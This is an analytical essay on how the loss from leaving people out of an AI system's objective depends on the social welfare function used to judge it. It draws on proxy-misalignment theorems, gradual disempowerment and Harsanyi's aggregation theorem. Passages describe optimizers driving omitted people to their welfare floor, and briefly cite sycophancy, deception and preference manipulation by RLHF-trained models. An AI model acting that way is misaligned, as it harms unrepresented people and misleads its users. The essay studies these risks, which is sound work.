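# Leaving people out of an objective: how the loss depends on the social welfare function

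## Welfare, aggregation and what it means to leave someone out

A social welfare function is a rule that gives an outcome a single score based on how well each person's life goes. Economists use such functions to compare taxes, health programmes and climate policies. They also matter for artificial intelligence, because a system whose actions affect many people balances their interests in some way, whether or not its designers chose how. For that reason, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats alignment, the effort to make AI systems respect human preferences, as a problem of social choice. A system's objective can weigh people badly or leave some of them out entirely, and the size of the loss from leaving people out depends heavily on the social welfare function used to judge the result.

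### Three ways to combine welfare levels

Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* describes a two-step method. An analyst first converts each possible outcome into a list of numbers, one per person, measuring lifetime well-being. The social welfare function then ranks the lists. Here w_i is person i's number, or welfare level, and N is the population size.

The utilitarian sum is w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N, so a unit of welfare adds the same amount to the total whoever receives it. A prioritarian function applies a function g to each person's level before adding, giving g(w_1) + g(w_2) + … + g(w_N). The function g is strictly increasing, so more welfare always raises the score, and strictly concave, so each further unit raises it by less than the one before. If g is the square root, moving someone from 1 to 2 adds √2 − √1, or about 0.41, to the score, while moving someone from 9 to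 10 adds √10 − √9, or about 0.16. Maximin scores an outcome by min(w_1, …, w_N), the level of the worst-off person. It descends from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out, Rawls was concerned with primary goods (things like income and liberties that any plan of life needs) rather than welfare.

One family of functions connects all three rules. Let g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for γ ≠ 1 and g(w) = log w for γ = 1, where γ is the inequality aversion. Setting γ = 0 gives the utilitarian sum, γ = 1/2 gives the square root up to a factor of two, and the ranking approaches maximin as γ grows without limit.

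In a case of Thomas Nagel's, a parent must choose between a suburb, which suits a healthy child, and a city, where a second child can get treatment for a serious condition. Derek Parfit used the case in the 1991 lecture that made prioritarianism prominent among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives his numbers for the two children's welfare, which are 25 for the healthy child and 9 for the sick child in the suburb, and 20 and 10 in the city. The suburb has the higher sum, 34 to 30, but maximin selects the city because its minimum is higher, 10 to 9. Adding the square roots of welfare (γ = 0.5) gives some priority to the worse off, but the suburb still ranks higher, 8.00 to 7.63. The city ranks higher only once γ passes about 1.9, so prioritarians can disagree about this case depending on how much priority they give the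 worse off.

Each rule has a drawback. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on learning from human feedback, defends the sum with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every individual's preferences over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, that the social ranking obeys them too and treats people alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then the social ranking must follow the sum of individual utilities. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare has to give up the last condition, as a coin toss shows. Suppose heads puts Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20, and tails does the reverse. Each expects 50, so if a gamble is worth its expected welfare to a person, both are indifferent between the toss and a certain 50. Yet the square root rule scores the certain outcome at 14.1 and the gamble at 13.4 however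 the coin lands.

A utilitarian is indifferent to a transfer from someone with welfare 10 to someone with welfare 2, provided total welfare stays the same. Many people find that hard to accept. Maximin has the most awkward implications of the three. It requires using a pill to keep the worst-off person's headaches from getting slightly worse, even when the same pill could cure thousands of slightly better-off people of a serious chronic illness.

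### A common unit for losses

The three scores are in different units, which makes it hard to say how much worse one rule rates an outcome than another does. Economists get round this with the equally distributed equivalent, the welfare level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. The idea goes back to Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1969, and Anthony Atkinson and Amartya Sen popularized it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. For a prioritarian function it is the level e that solves N × g(e) = g(w_1) + … + g(w_N). With two people, at levels 1 and 9:

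| Rule | Score | Equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 1 + 9 = 10 | 5 |
| Square root | √1 + √9 = 4 | 4 |
| Maximin | 1 | 1 |

Under the square-root rule, then, having two people at 4 is as good as having one at 1 and one at 9. Someone who accepts that rule would give up to a fifth of total welfare to eliminate the inequality, while someone who accepts maximin would give up to four fifths.

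### The objective and the standard of judgment

An optimizer usually maximizes a different function from the one people use to judge its work. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this gap. A human cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy utility function that includes only some of them. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommender value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the recommender's objective includes only revenue and engagement.

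The same gap arises when the objective leaves out people. The training objective is the function that the optimizer maximizes, and the evaluating function is the social welfare function that covers everyone who counts. An omitted person counts in the evaluating function but has weight zero in the training objective. The omitted share, p, is the fraction of the population that is omitted.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that human raters prefer, is a current example. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if developers train one reward model on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting system optimizes an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. The welfare function a developer uses may also differ in form from the one its critics use. For example,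 the developer might train on a plain sum over raters, while critics apply maximin to the whole public.

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, notes that people may disagree about whether the evaluating function should count the interests of past and future generations, or of other forms of life.

### Absent, underweighted, misread

A single formula can represent several ways a training objective can fail a person. Let the objective be a_1 g(m_1) + … + a_N g(m_N), where a_i is the weight on person i and m_i is the system's measure of that person's welfare. In a complete objective, every weight is 1 and every m_i equals the person's actual welfare, w_i.

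An absent person has a_i = 0, so nothing that happens to them changes the score. A person with a weight between 0 and 1 is present but underweighted. Speakers of a minority language who supply a handful of ratings among millions may be in this position. Harm to them still lowers the score, but a smaller gain elsewhere can offset it than if they had full weight. A person whom the system misreads may have full weight, but m_i differs from w_i. For example, someone who clicks on articles that leave them miserable has full weight in an engagement metric, but their clicks are a poor measure of their welfare.

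The line between misreading a person and leaving them out can blur. If m_i omits one attribute of a life, such as health, the person keeps some protection through the others, but if it omits every attribute, they might as well be absent. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, apply social choice theory to concepts with many dimensions by treating each dimension as akin to an individual. One can reverse the analogy by relabelling Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes as persons. The algebra is the same for omitted attributes and omitted people, but its moral meaning differs, as a small example shows.

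Ann and Bob each have an income and a health score, and each one's welfare is the sum of the two. In outcome X, Ann has (1, 1) and Bob has (2, 2), so their welfare levels are 2 and 4. In outcome Y, Ann has (1, 2) and Bob has (2, 1), so both are at 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these distributions in its entry on normative economics to show why one should assess each person's whole situation before aggregating across people. Total income and total health are the same in X and Y, so only a person-by-person view shows that Ann has less of both than Bob in X. If the objective omits health, X and Y look identical, with Ann at 1 and Bob at 2 in both. If it omits Ann instead, X scores higher because Bob has 4 there and 3 in Y, even though X is worse for Ann.

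Another question is who has the authority to set the exchange rate. If an objective omits Ann's health, her own preferences determine how much income would make up for a given loss of it, and a designer can in principle ask her. There is no such answer when Ann loses and Bob gains, because Bob's gain does not compensate Ann.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve make a similar point with a medical case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in its entry on prioritarianism. Anandi has an even chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment and must choose a treatment beforehand. One treatment leaves her at 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight; the other leaves her at 2 or 10. Her expected welfare is 5.5 with the first and 6 with the second, which gives her a good reason to take the gamble. That reason disappears if the same numbers are split between two people.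 Bernard, who has the severe impairment, would be left at 2 instead of 4 so that Chimwala, who has the slight one, could rise from 7 to 10. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that the usual form of prioritarianism under risk treats both cases alike. Some prioritarians reply that their principle governs only conflicts between people, and others that extra weight on the bad outcome is right even within one life. They disagree about Anandi's case, but neither side denies that the choice between Bernard and Chimwala is a question of distribution. Leaving Bernard out of the objective settles that question without anyone having considered it.

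### Comparable numbers and a meaningful zero

All of this assumes that welfare numbers can be compared between people. Without such comparisons, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and no rule can satisfy a short list of modest conditions, which include respecting unanimous preferences and not having a dictator. Different rules need different kinds of comparison. Maximin requires comparing levels of welfare, to identify who is worst off. The utilitarian sum only requires comparing gains and losses, so adding 5 to Ann's number in every outcome doesn't change how it ranks the outcomes.

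The power functions need more than either, namely a meaningful zero point. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) gives an example in which Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and a planner can raise both by 1 or raise Bob alone by 3. If their starting level is 0, the sum of square roots is higher when both are helped (2 against 1.73). If the same misery is labelled 100 instead, the sum is higher when only Bob is helped (20.15 against 20.10), even though the lives being compared are the same.

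A common choice for zero is a neutral life, one neither worth living nor worth not living. But some lives may well be worse than neutral, and the square root and logarithm are undefined for negative welfare levels. Placing zero at the worst possible life avoids negative numbers, but Nebel doubts that such a life exists, since it always seems possible to add more suffering. He concludes that prioritarians should reject the power family. Adler favours it because its members are the only prioritarian functions whose rankings stay the same when the unit of welfare changes. Whichever of them is right, the arithmetic works for a fixed population whose welfare levels are all above zero. It doesn't cover levels below zero, which is a real limitation for a theory about people whom an optimizer may harm badly.

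Anyone can relabel √w as "welfare" and call the square-root rule utilitarian. The standard reply is that one must fix the measure of welfare on independent grounds before choosing the rule, and a number such as 0.01 has a definite meaning only after that.

Suppose an optimizer with a complete objective brings everyone in a population of 100 to welfare level 1. Now suppose one person is left out of the objective, so that p = 0.01. The optimizer gains nothing by sparing that person and may gain by using up what they had, so they fall to their floor, b = 0.01, the lowest level to which it can drive them. To keep the loss separate from any benefit to others, let the remaining 99 stay at 1. The incomplete objective gives both outcomes the same score, since none of its terms has changed. Under every evaluating function in the family, the equally distributed equivalent of the original outcome is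 1. For the new outcome, it ranges from 0.99 down to 0.01, depending on γ.

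## Why an optimizer pushes omitted people towards their floor

The example of 100 people assumed that the omitted person ends up at the floor. This assumption needs an argument, because an optimizer that ignores someone might leave them alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give one for omitted attributes, and most of their mathematics also applies to omitted people.

### The model with people in place of attributes

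A state in their model is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The human's utility U rises with all of them, while the robot's proxy depends on only J of them. A constraint function C measures the resources each state uses, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, b_i. The robot starts from some initial state and moves through feasible states so that the proxy approaches the highest value it can take. The theorems hold for any such route.

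We can treat each attribute as one person's welfare. A state is then a list (w_1, …, w_N), U is the evaluating function, the proxy is the training objective, and b_i is person i's floor. The training objective includes J people and omits the other N − J. The constraint describes which distributions of welfare the available land, energy and labour can support.

By Theorem 1, if the optimization converges to a final state, every omitted person is at their floor in that state. Suppose instead that it converged to a state in which Ann, who is omitted, was above her floor. Lowering her welfare slightly would free some resources, because C is strictly increasing, and those resources would be enough to raise the welfare of Bob, who is included, by at least a little, because C is continuous. Ann's loss would leave the training objective unchanged and Bob's gain would increase it, so the original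 state was not the best one available and the optimizer would not have ended there.

The proof doesn't depend on how large Ann's loss is relative to Bob's gain. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl can have any welfare levels whose squares add up to 12 or less, so that all three could have 2, and let Ann's floor be 0. Lowering Ann's welfare from 0.1 to 0 allows Bob's and Carl's to rise by about 0.001 each. An optimizer that counts only Bob and Carl will still make that trade.

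The argument also depends little on how the training objective combines the welfare of the people it includes. The proof requires only that the objective be continuous and strictly increasing in each included person's welfare, which is true of the utilitarian sum and of every prioritarian function. Maximin is not strictly increasing, because raising Bob's welfare changes nothing if Carl is worse off. But the argument still works if the optimizer spreads what it takes from Ann over everyone included.

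Theorem 1 describes where the process ends but not how long it takes. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of the model, Neth points out that one cannot say how quickly the decline comes without further assumptions about the route the process takes. Overall utility may even rise at first, as it did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender before levelling off and falling.

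### When the outcome is bad overall

Other people gain when Ann falls to her floor, so her fall doesn't by itself make the outcome worse. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the losses must outweigh the gains. It requires that, for every value u of the evaluating function, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and score at least u form a compact set when the floors are ignored. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction from a state in the set leads to a state that either violates the resource constraint or scores below u. If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, optimizing an incomplete objective eventually brings the evaluating function down to u or lower, provided that an omitted person's floor is low enough. Without compactness, this isn't guaranteed.

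The proof extends the one for Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the states that score at least u is best for the training objective. If Ann's floor is low enough, the optimizer can take a little more from her even in that state and give it to Bob, which raises the training objective. So the states that come closest to maximizing the training objective all score less than u.

For people, compactness means that no gain to others can make up for an unlimited decline in one person's welfare. Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, where true utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and each feature has a floor of 0. If x and y are read as the base-2 logarithms of two people's welfare levels, the two people share 20 units of welfare, each has a floor of 1, and true utility is the prioritarian function with γ = 1. An objective that counts only the first person leads to the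 distribution (19, 1).

Under this logarithmic rule, the equally distributed equivalent for two people is the square root of the product of their levels, here √19, or about 4.36. If both people started at 8, the outcome is much worse than the start. If both started at 4, it is slightly better, although the second person has lost three quarters of their welfare. Compactness holds in both cases, which illustrates Neth's first objection to the theorem. It shows that optimization would do harm if the floors were low enough, but they may not be. Starting from (4, 4), the omitted person's floor would have to be below about 0.83 for the result to be worse than the start.

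A utilitarian would call the move from (8, 8) to (19, 1) an improvement, since the total rises from 16 to 20. Compactness fails for the sum here because welfare passes between the two people at a constant rate, so one person's welfare could fall without limit while the other's rose by the same amount.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition for compactness. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i), where s_i is the attribute's value. For a person, this is how much the evaluating function gains per unit of resources spent on them. Compactness holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms, one per person, if each person's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as they become better off, and if an extra unit of welfare always takes at least some fixed amount of resources. Sensitivity can fall because the evaluating function gives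 less weight to gains for the better off, as a prioritarian function does, or because welfare takes more resources to produce, as when a tenth visit to the doctor helps less than the first. For a utilitarian function, it can fall only for the second reason. The proposition as stated doesn't cover the power functions, because it requires functions defined at every welfare level, including negative ones.

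Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any evaluating function with a lowest possible value. When welfare cannot go below zero, neither can a sum of square roots, so no outcome is arbitrarily bad by that rule, but pushing people to their floors may still be a disaster. The condition also depends on the scale of the score. As the omitted person's welfare approaches zero, the logarithmic score falls without limit, while its equally distributed equivalent only approaches zero. Both rank outcomes in the same order, so "arbitrarily low" sounds alarming partly because of the scale chosen.

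Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Applied to people, Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible outcome leave at least one omitted person above their floor. Neth supports this by comparing features to agents who bargain over a fixed stock of resources, where nobody represents the omitted features. A good bargain would give at least one of them something. Actual Balance is stronger. It requires that some omitted person be above their floor now, and that every feasible outcome that puts that person at the floor be worse than the status quo. Together with Theorem 1, Actual Balance implies that optimization eventually leaves things worse than at the start.

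Actual Balance is easier to accept for attributes than for people. A life without any health is plausibly bad whatever else it contains, but whether one person's fall outweighs gains to millions depends on the social welfare function. Under maximin, Actual Balance holds whenever an omitted person's floor is below the level of whoever is worst off today. Under the sum, it fails if the others can gain at least as much in total as the omitted person loses. Under the logarithmic rule, it holds in the two-person example starting from (8, 8) and fails starting from (4, 4). Theorem 1 is compatible with all these rules, but whether its result is a loss depends on which rule is used.

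### Objectives that mention everyone

Neth calls a proxy that leaves out some features a subset proxy, and notes that there are other kinds. A proxy may cover every feature but combine them too simply, for instance by adding them without weights when the right weights are unknown. An objective of this kind would be safe if omission were the only problem.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an optimizer can drive human value down even when its objective includes every attribute that humans care about. In one of the paper's models, training guarantees that the agent's value function is continuous and strictly increasing in each of these attributes, but the function may still trade them off at the wrong rates. Suppose that the feasible set is bounded, and call a state Pareto-optimal if no attribute can rise without another falling.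 Then some proxy of this kind brings human value to a level η or lower, in the limit of optimizing power, if and only if some Pareto-optimal state is worth η or less. The "only if" direction holds because a proxy that increases in every attribute can reach its maximum only at a Pareto-optimal state. For the "if" direction, the paper takes any such state worth η or less and constructs a proxy with its unique maximum there. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

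The distribution (19, 1) is Pareto-optimal in the two-person case, so some objective that counts both people leads to it. One example is a weighted sum with weight 1 on the first person and 0.99 on the second, since each unit moved from the second person to the first raises the sum by 0.01. Someone with a slightly lower weight can therefore end up exactly where an omitted person does, although a concave training objective would behave differently.

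This result is weaker than Theorem 1 in one respect, because only some of the objectives that include Ann put her at her floor, while every strictly increasing objective that omits her does so if the optimization converges. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that estimating how likely training is to produce one would require a probability distribution over proxies. They also find that optimization can end at the worst feasible outcome only if the feasible set has an unusual shape.

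### Rivalry and shared interests

Theorem 1 assumes that C increases with each person's welfare. Of the theorem's assumptions, this is the hardest to carry over from attributes to people. It amounts to complete rivalry, meaning that whatever keeps an omitted person above their floor would also be of some use to someone included.

Land, energy and raw materials often fit this description. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society through steady AI progress, without any sudden takeover. In one of its scenarios, AI systems outcompete people for such resources, and necessities become unaffordable in an economy that looks rich. Other goods aren't rival. A medical leaflet is just as useful to Bob if Ann reads it too. If Bob can do as well as possible whatever happens to Ann, the training objective has the same maximum wherever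 she ends up, and Theorem 1 no longer implies that optimizing pushes her down. The optimizer could still harm her as a side effect, because doing so wouldn't lower the objective.

Stronger optimization tends to create rivalry where there was none. A weak optimizer may leave Ann's land alone because it has found no use for it, and a stronger one is more likely to find a use. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes produces a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. It compares a robot that acts at random, falls over and lies there with a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to maximize an arbitrary reward function. An objective that leaves out Ann could be almost as arbitrary for her, even if it contains a great deal of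 information about Bob.

The optimizer may keep taking from Ann even when Bob has everything he could want. Neth notes that the results still hold if each feature is an expected value rather than a certain one. Taking Ann's land might then be worthwhile if it slightly raises the chance that Bob keeps what he has.

Shared interests protect an omitted person when the best way to help someone included also helps them. Suppose cleaning a town's air takes 3 units of resources and benefits Ann and Bob equally, while giving Bob the same benefit with a filter in his house takes 4. An optimizer that counts only Bob cleans the air. If it then finds a way to make the filter for 2 units, it installs the filter instead, and Ann breathes dirty air. In any data from before that discovery, their welfare would be closely correlated, so Bob could look like a good stand-in for Ann. Neth warns that correlations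 like this can vanish under optimization, and the pressure to minimize whatever the objective leaves out explains why.

Some interests that Bob and Ann share cannot be served for Bob alone. If a disaster would kill them both and nothing could save only Bob, even a perfect optimizer has to prevent it for his sake. But this protects only the part of Ann's welfare that she cannot lose without Bob losing too. She may stay alive and still end up at her floor in every other respect.

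### Usefulness, protest and exit

An omitted person may also produce something that included people want. Suppose a worker at welfare level w produces 4√w units of output and uses w units. The surplus is 4√w − w, which is largest at w = 4. An optimizer that maximizes only the surplus keeps the worker at 4, even if the floor is 0. Below w = 4, raising the worker's welfare adds more output than it uses, so C isn't increasing in the worker's welfare and the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

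The worker's protection here depends on their productivity, which can fall quickly. If machines reduce the value of the worker's output to a quarter of what it was, the surplus becomes √w − w, and the w that maximizes it drops from 4 to 0.25. Once a machine does the whole job for less than the worker's upkeep, the optimizer pushes the worker to the floor.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people partly because they have depended on them. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers can buy things mainly because they can do useful work. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit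 and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence much more widely.

Their argument concerns people in general, but the mechanism applies more strongly to a group that the objective omits, because the group's usefulness may be most of the protection it has. Rentier states are reasonable evidence that dependence matters, but weaker evidence about what happens when it disappears entirely, since even those governments need people to run the army and the police. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for describing too little of the social processes they rely on.

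The protection people get from protest and exit often depends on their usefulness as well. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) presents a game in which a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can accept the loss and get 0, leave and get E, or protest at a cost c. Leaving can mean emigrating, moving money abroad, or withdrawing support. A citizen who stays is worth L to the government.

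Suppose the government ignores the citizen's protest. The citizen then leaves only if E is greater than 0. If it is, the government can either return the benefit and keep L or keep the benefit and lose L, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. If E is 0 or less, the citizen stays anyway, and the government keeps both. Protest therefore works only for people who have somewhere better to go and whose loyalty is worth more than what the government took. For someone whom machines have replaced, L may be close to zero, in which case threatening to leave achieves nothing.

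The game leaves out the damage that protest does, because in its set-up the government bears that damage whether it gives way or not. But a protest that continues until the government gives way can protect people who produce nothing, as long as the government loses less by meeting their demands than by suppressing them. People who cannot leave may be more willing to organize such a protest. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous forces to reduce what a government loses by suppressing protest, and a strong optimizer would choose whichever option loses it less. People who do not yet exist cannot protest.

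Being able to leave can also raise a person's floor. If Ann can reach a place that the optimizer doesn't control and have welfare E there, the optimizer cannot push her below E, whether or not it needs her. This protection can withstand any amount of optimization in the territory the optimizer controls, but only while some territory remains outside its control, and a sufficiently powerful optimizer might have a use for that territory too.

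### Concern from the people who count

Included people may care how the omitted are doing, and even mild concern can keep the omitted off their floor if many people share it. In the population of 100 with one person left out, suppose that each of the other 99 gains 0.02 in welfare for every unit that the omitted person gains. If resources convert into welfare one for one, giving a unit to the omitted person takes 1 from the others' welfare and adds back 99 × 0.02 = 1.98. An optimizer that maximizes the sum of the 99 people's welfare therefore raises the omitted person's welfare too. If only 40 people cared this much, the transfer would add back just 0.8, and the omitted person would go to the floor. In this linear example the transfers would continue for as long as resources allowed, but if concern fades as the omitted person becomes better off, they stop at some intermediate level.

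Unlike the other protections, this kind of concern changes the objective. If the 99 people's welfare depends on the omitted person's, the training objective rises when the omitted person gains, and Theorem 1 no longer applies to that person. A stronger optimizer would then be better at helping the omitted person. Hostility has the opposite effect. If Bob would enjoy seeing Ann suffer, an optimizer that serves Bob may harm her even when it has no use for her resources.

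Bob's concern for Ann, the omitted person, can keep protecting her under very strong optimization only if it is about how she actually fares and the objective measures it that way. If the training signal is Bob's own report of how satisfied he is, a comforting but false account of Ann's life scores as well as a true one and may be much easier to provide. The risk is plausible, since Neth cites sycophancy and deception in models trained with RLHF as cases where optimization has produced what users like at the expense of what they value. An optimizer could also make Bob care less about Ann. He is easier to satisfy if he no longer thinks about her, so an objective that scores him by whatever preferences he ends up with rewards the optimizer for changing them. To protect Ann, the objective would have to use the concern Bob has now and what actually happens to her.

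## How much is lost under a utilitarian sum

If none of these protections holds, omitted people fall to their floor, as in Theorem 1. A utilitarian measures the loss by the change in total welfare or, equivalently, in average welfare, which is the sum's equally distributed equivalent. In many cases this loss is no larger than the omitted people's share of the population, and it can be much smaller.

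### Why the share is usually the limit

Suppose everyone would have welfare 1 under a complete objective, but the training objective omits a share p of the population. Their welfare falls to b, and nobody else loses. The new average is at least (1 − p) + pb, so the average drops by at most p(1 − b). If b is zero or higher, the drop is no more than p. If one person in 100 falls to 0.01 and everyone else stays at 1, the average falls from 1 to 0.9901.

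There is some justification for assuming that nobody else loses. An optimizer that counts only some people could still choose the outcome in which everyone has 1. If it maximizes the sum over the people it includes, it will choose something else only if they do at least as well in total. The same is true if it maximizes a prioritarian function or maximin, because it would replace equal levels of 1 only with a distribution whose equally distributed equivalent is at least 1, and the average is never below that equivalent. This argument requires an optimizer that finds the best outcome for its objective, since one that makes mistakes could leave everyone worse off.

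When people would have had different levels of welfare, the largest possible loss is the omitted people's share of total welfare, not their share of the population. If welfare cannot fall below zero, omitting 10 of 100 people can reduce total welfare by up to half if those 10 would have had half of it, but by at most 2% if they would have had 2%. So with a utilitarian sum, the possible loss is smallest when the omitted people would have been badly off even under a complete objective.

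### What the others gain

This limit excludes any gains to the included people. If welfare is linear in a resource that can pass freely between people, those gains cancel the loss. In the example of 100 people, the 0.99 units that the omitted person loses would raise each of the others from 1 to 1.01, so the average would stay at 1 and a utilitarian would judge the outcome no worse.

Under a utilitarian sum, the people included in an objective usually gain less than the omitted people lose. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender, true utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If the attributes are four people's welfare levels, optimizing a complete objective gives each person 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing an objective that omits two people reduces their welfare to zero and raises the other two to √50, about 7.07 each, for a total of 14.14.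 Omitting half the people lowers the total by 29%, because the included gain 4.14 units while the omitted lose 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the total for every pair of attributes that a proxy could include, and for each pair the total also ended lower than it was before optimization.

The size of the others' gain depends on how quickly welfare becomes harder to produce. Suppose that keeping a person at level w takes w^k units of a fixed stock, where k is at least 1, and that the floor is zero. An optimizer that maximizes the sum over the people it includes then reduces total welfare to (1 − p)^(1 − 1/k) of what it would have been. For four people, the losses are:

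| Resources needed for level w | One omitted | Two omitted | Three omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| w² | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| w³ | 17% | 37% | 60% |
| Limit as k grows | 25% | 50% | 75% |

As k grows, the resources taken from the omitted become nearly useless to everyone else, and the loss approaches the omitted share.

### Where the limit fails

With squares, a welfare level of −3 takes as many resources as a level of 3, so the optimizer gains nothing by pushing anyone below zero. In other settings it might, for example if letting people suffer gets more work out of them. The expression p(1 − b) still gives the largest possible drop in the average, but it exceeds p when b is negative and grows without limit as b falls. If b is −1, omitting one person in 100 can reduce the total by 2%. If b is −99, that person's suffering can cancel the welfare of all the others and bring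 the average to zero.

These percentages depend on where zero is set, but the sum's ranking of outcomes does not. If we set zero at the welfare level previously labelled −99, everyone would start at 100, and the same fall would take the total from 10,000 to 9,900, a loss of only 1%. The loss is 100 units of welfare in both cases. "At most their share" is therefore informative only if zero represents something meaningful, such as a neutral life.

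Welfare losses can also be unlimited when resources are limited. Suppose that a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their resources, and that each of 100 people has about 2.72 units, which gives them welfare 1. If the optimizer leaves one person with 0.01 units and divides the rest equally, that person's welfare falls to −4.6, the others' rises to 1.01, and the average drops to 0.954. Leaving out 1% of the people therefore reduces total welfare by 4.6%. As the omitted person's resources approach zero, the plain sum goes to minus infinity. A prioritarian with γ = 1 who treated the resources themselves as welfare would give each outcome the same score as this plain sum, so a concave relation between resources and welfare can have the same effect as a concave function of welfare.

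The sum falls very slowly in this example, however. The optimizer would have to leave the omitted person with less than 10^−43 units to bring the average down to zero. Anyone would die long before that, so the logarithm is a more reliable guide to ordinary incomes than to extreme deprivation, and the loss in practice depends on how bad a life can actually become.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

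A small fall in total welfare is reassuring only if the total is the right standard. The main argument for the total is Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem, which derives the sum from the axioms of expected utility and a condition on unanimous indifference. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replaces that condition with a stronger one, strong Pareto, by which a gamble that is at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, is better overall. The theorem then yields a sum of individual utilities, given a suitable utility scale for each person.

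The proof has two main steps. First, by the Pareto condition, two gambles that give every person the same expected utility are equally good overall, so the overall value depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Second, a coin toss between two gambles gives each person the average of their expected utilities from the two, and by the axioms its overall value must be the average of the two overall values. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, has this property. Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied new proofs.

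An objective that omits Ann violates strong Pareto, because it scores two outcomes equally even when one is better for her and the same for everyone else. In the version of Harsanyi's theorem in *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2025), strong Pareto makes every weight positive, and a separate impartiality condition makes the weights equal. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) also considers a weaker Pareto condition, which requires only that an outcome at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall. That condition allows zero weights, so an objective that leaves Ann out can satisfy every other part of Harsanyi's argument.

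Nascimento's main result is that the theorem still holds approximately when its assumptions are slightly violated. Suppose a planner never scores an outcome more than ε below an alternative that is better for nobody. Then the planner's utility function is within ε/2 of some weighted sum, although some of the weights may be zero.

Even strong Pareto, on its own, allows Ann to count for almost nothing, though it rules out ignoring her completely. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted sum of well-being. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so changing the unit of Ann's scale can turn a weight of 0.01 into a weight of 1.

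Rejecting the sum can mean overriding a preference that everyone affected shares. *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) gives an example with two people, Abel and Beth. A safe option gives each of them 45. A risky option gives one of them 80 and the other 20, depending on a fair coin. Both prefer the risky option, which gives each an expected 50. But anyone who thinks it better for a whole population to be at 45 than for half to be at 80 and half at 20 must choose the safe option for Abel and Beth. This case is harder for a critic of the sum to dismiss than the earlier coin toss between Carlie and Dave, who were both merely indifferent.

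One response is that the Pareto condition shouldn't apply before the coin lands, because Abel and Beth know that one of them will end up far worse off than the other. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails if people disagree about the probabilities.

Another objection, from Sen and the economist John Weymark, is that Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of gambles and may not measure well-being. For example, if everyone is cautious and their utility is the square root of their welfare, the sum of utilities is a prioritarian function of welfare. Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so there was no independent scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. If that is right, the size of the loss from omitting someone depends partly on a choice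 of scale.

### Who bears the loss

In the linear example, one person loses almost everything so that 99 others can each gain 1%, and the total doesn't change. Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." The philosopher Robert Nozick added that the person sacrificed gets no greater good in return. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI, that a single aggregate objective can conceal who gains and who loses when a system optimizes it at scale. It proposes allowing trade-offs between people only above agreed floors.

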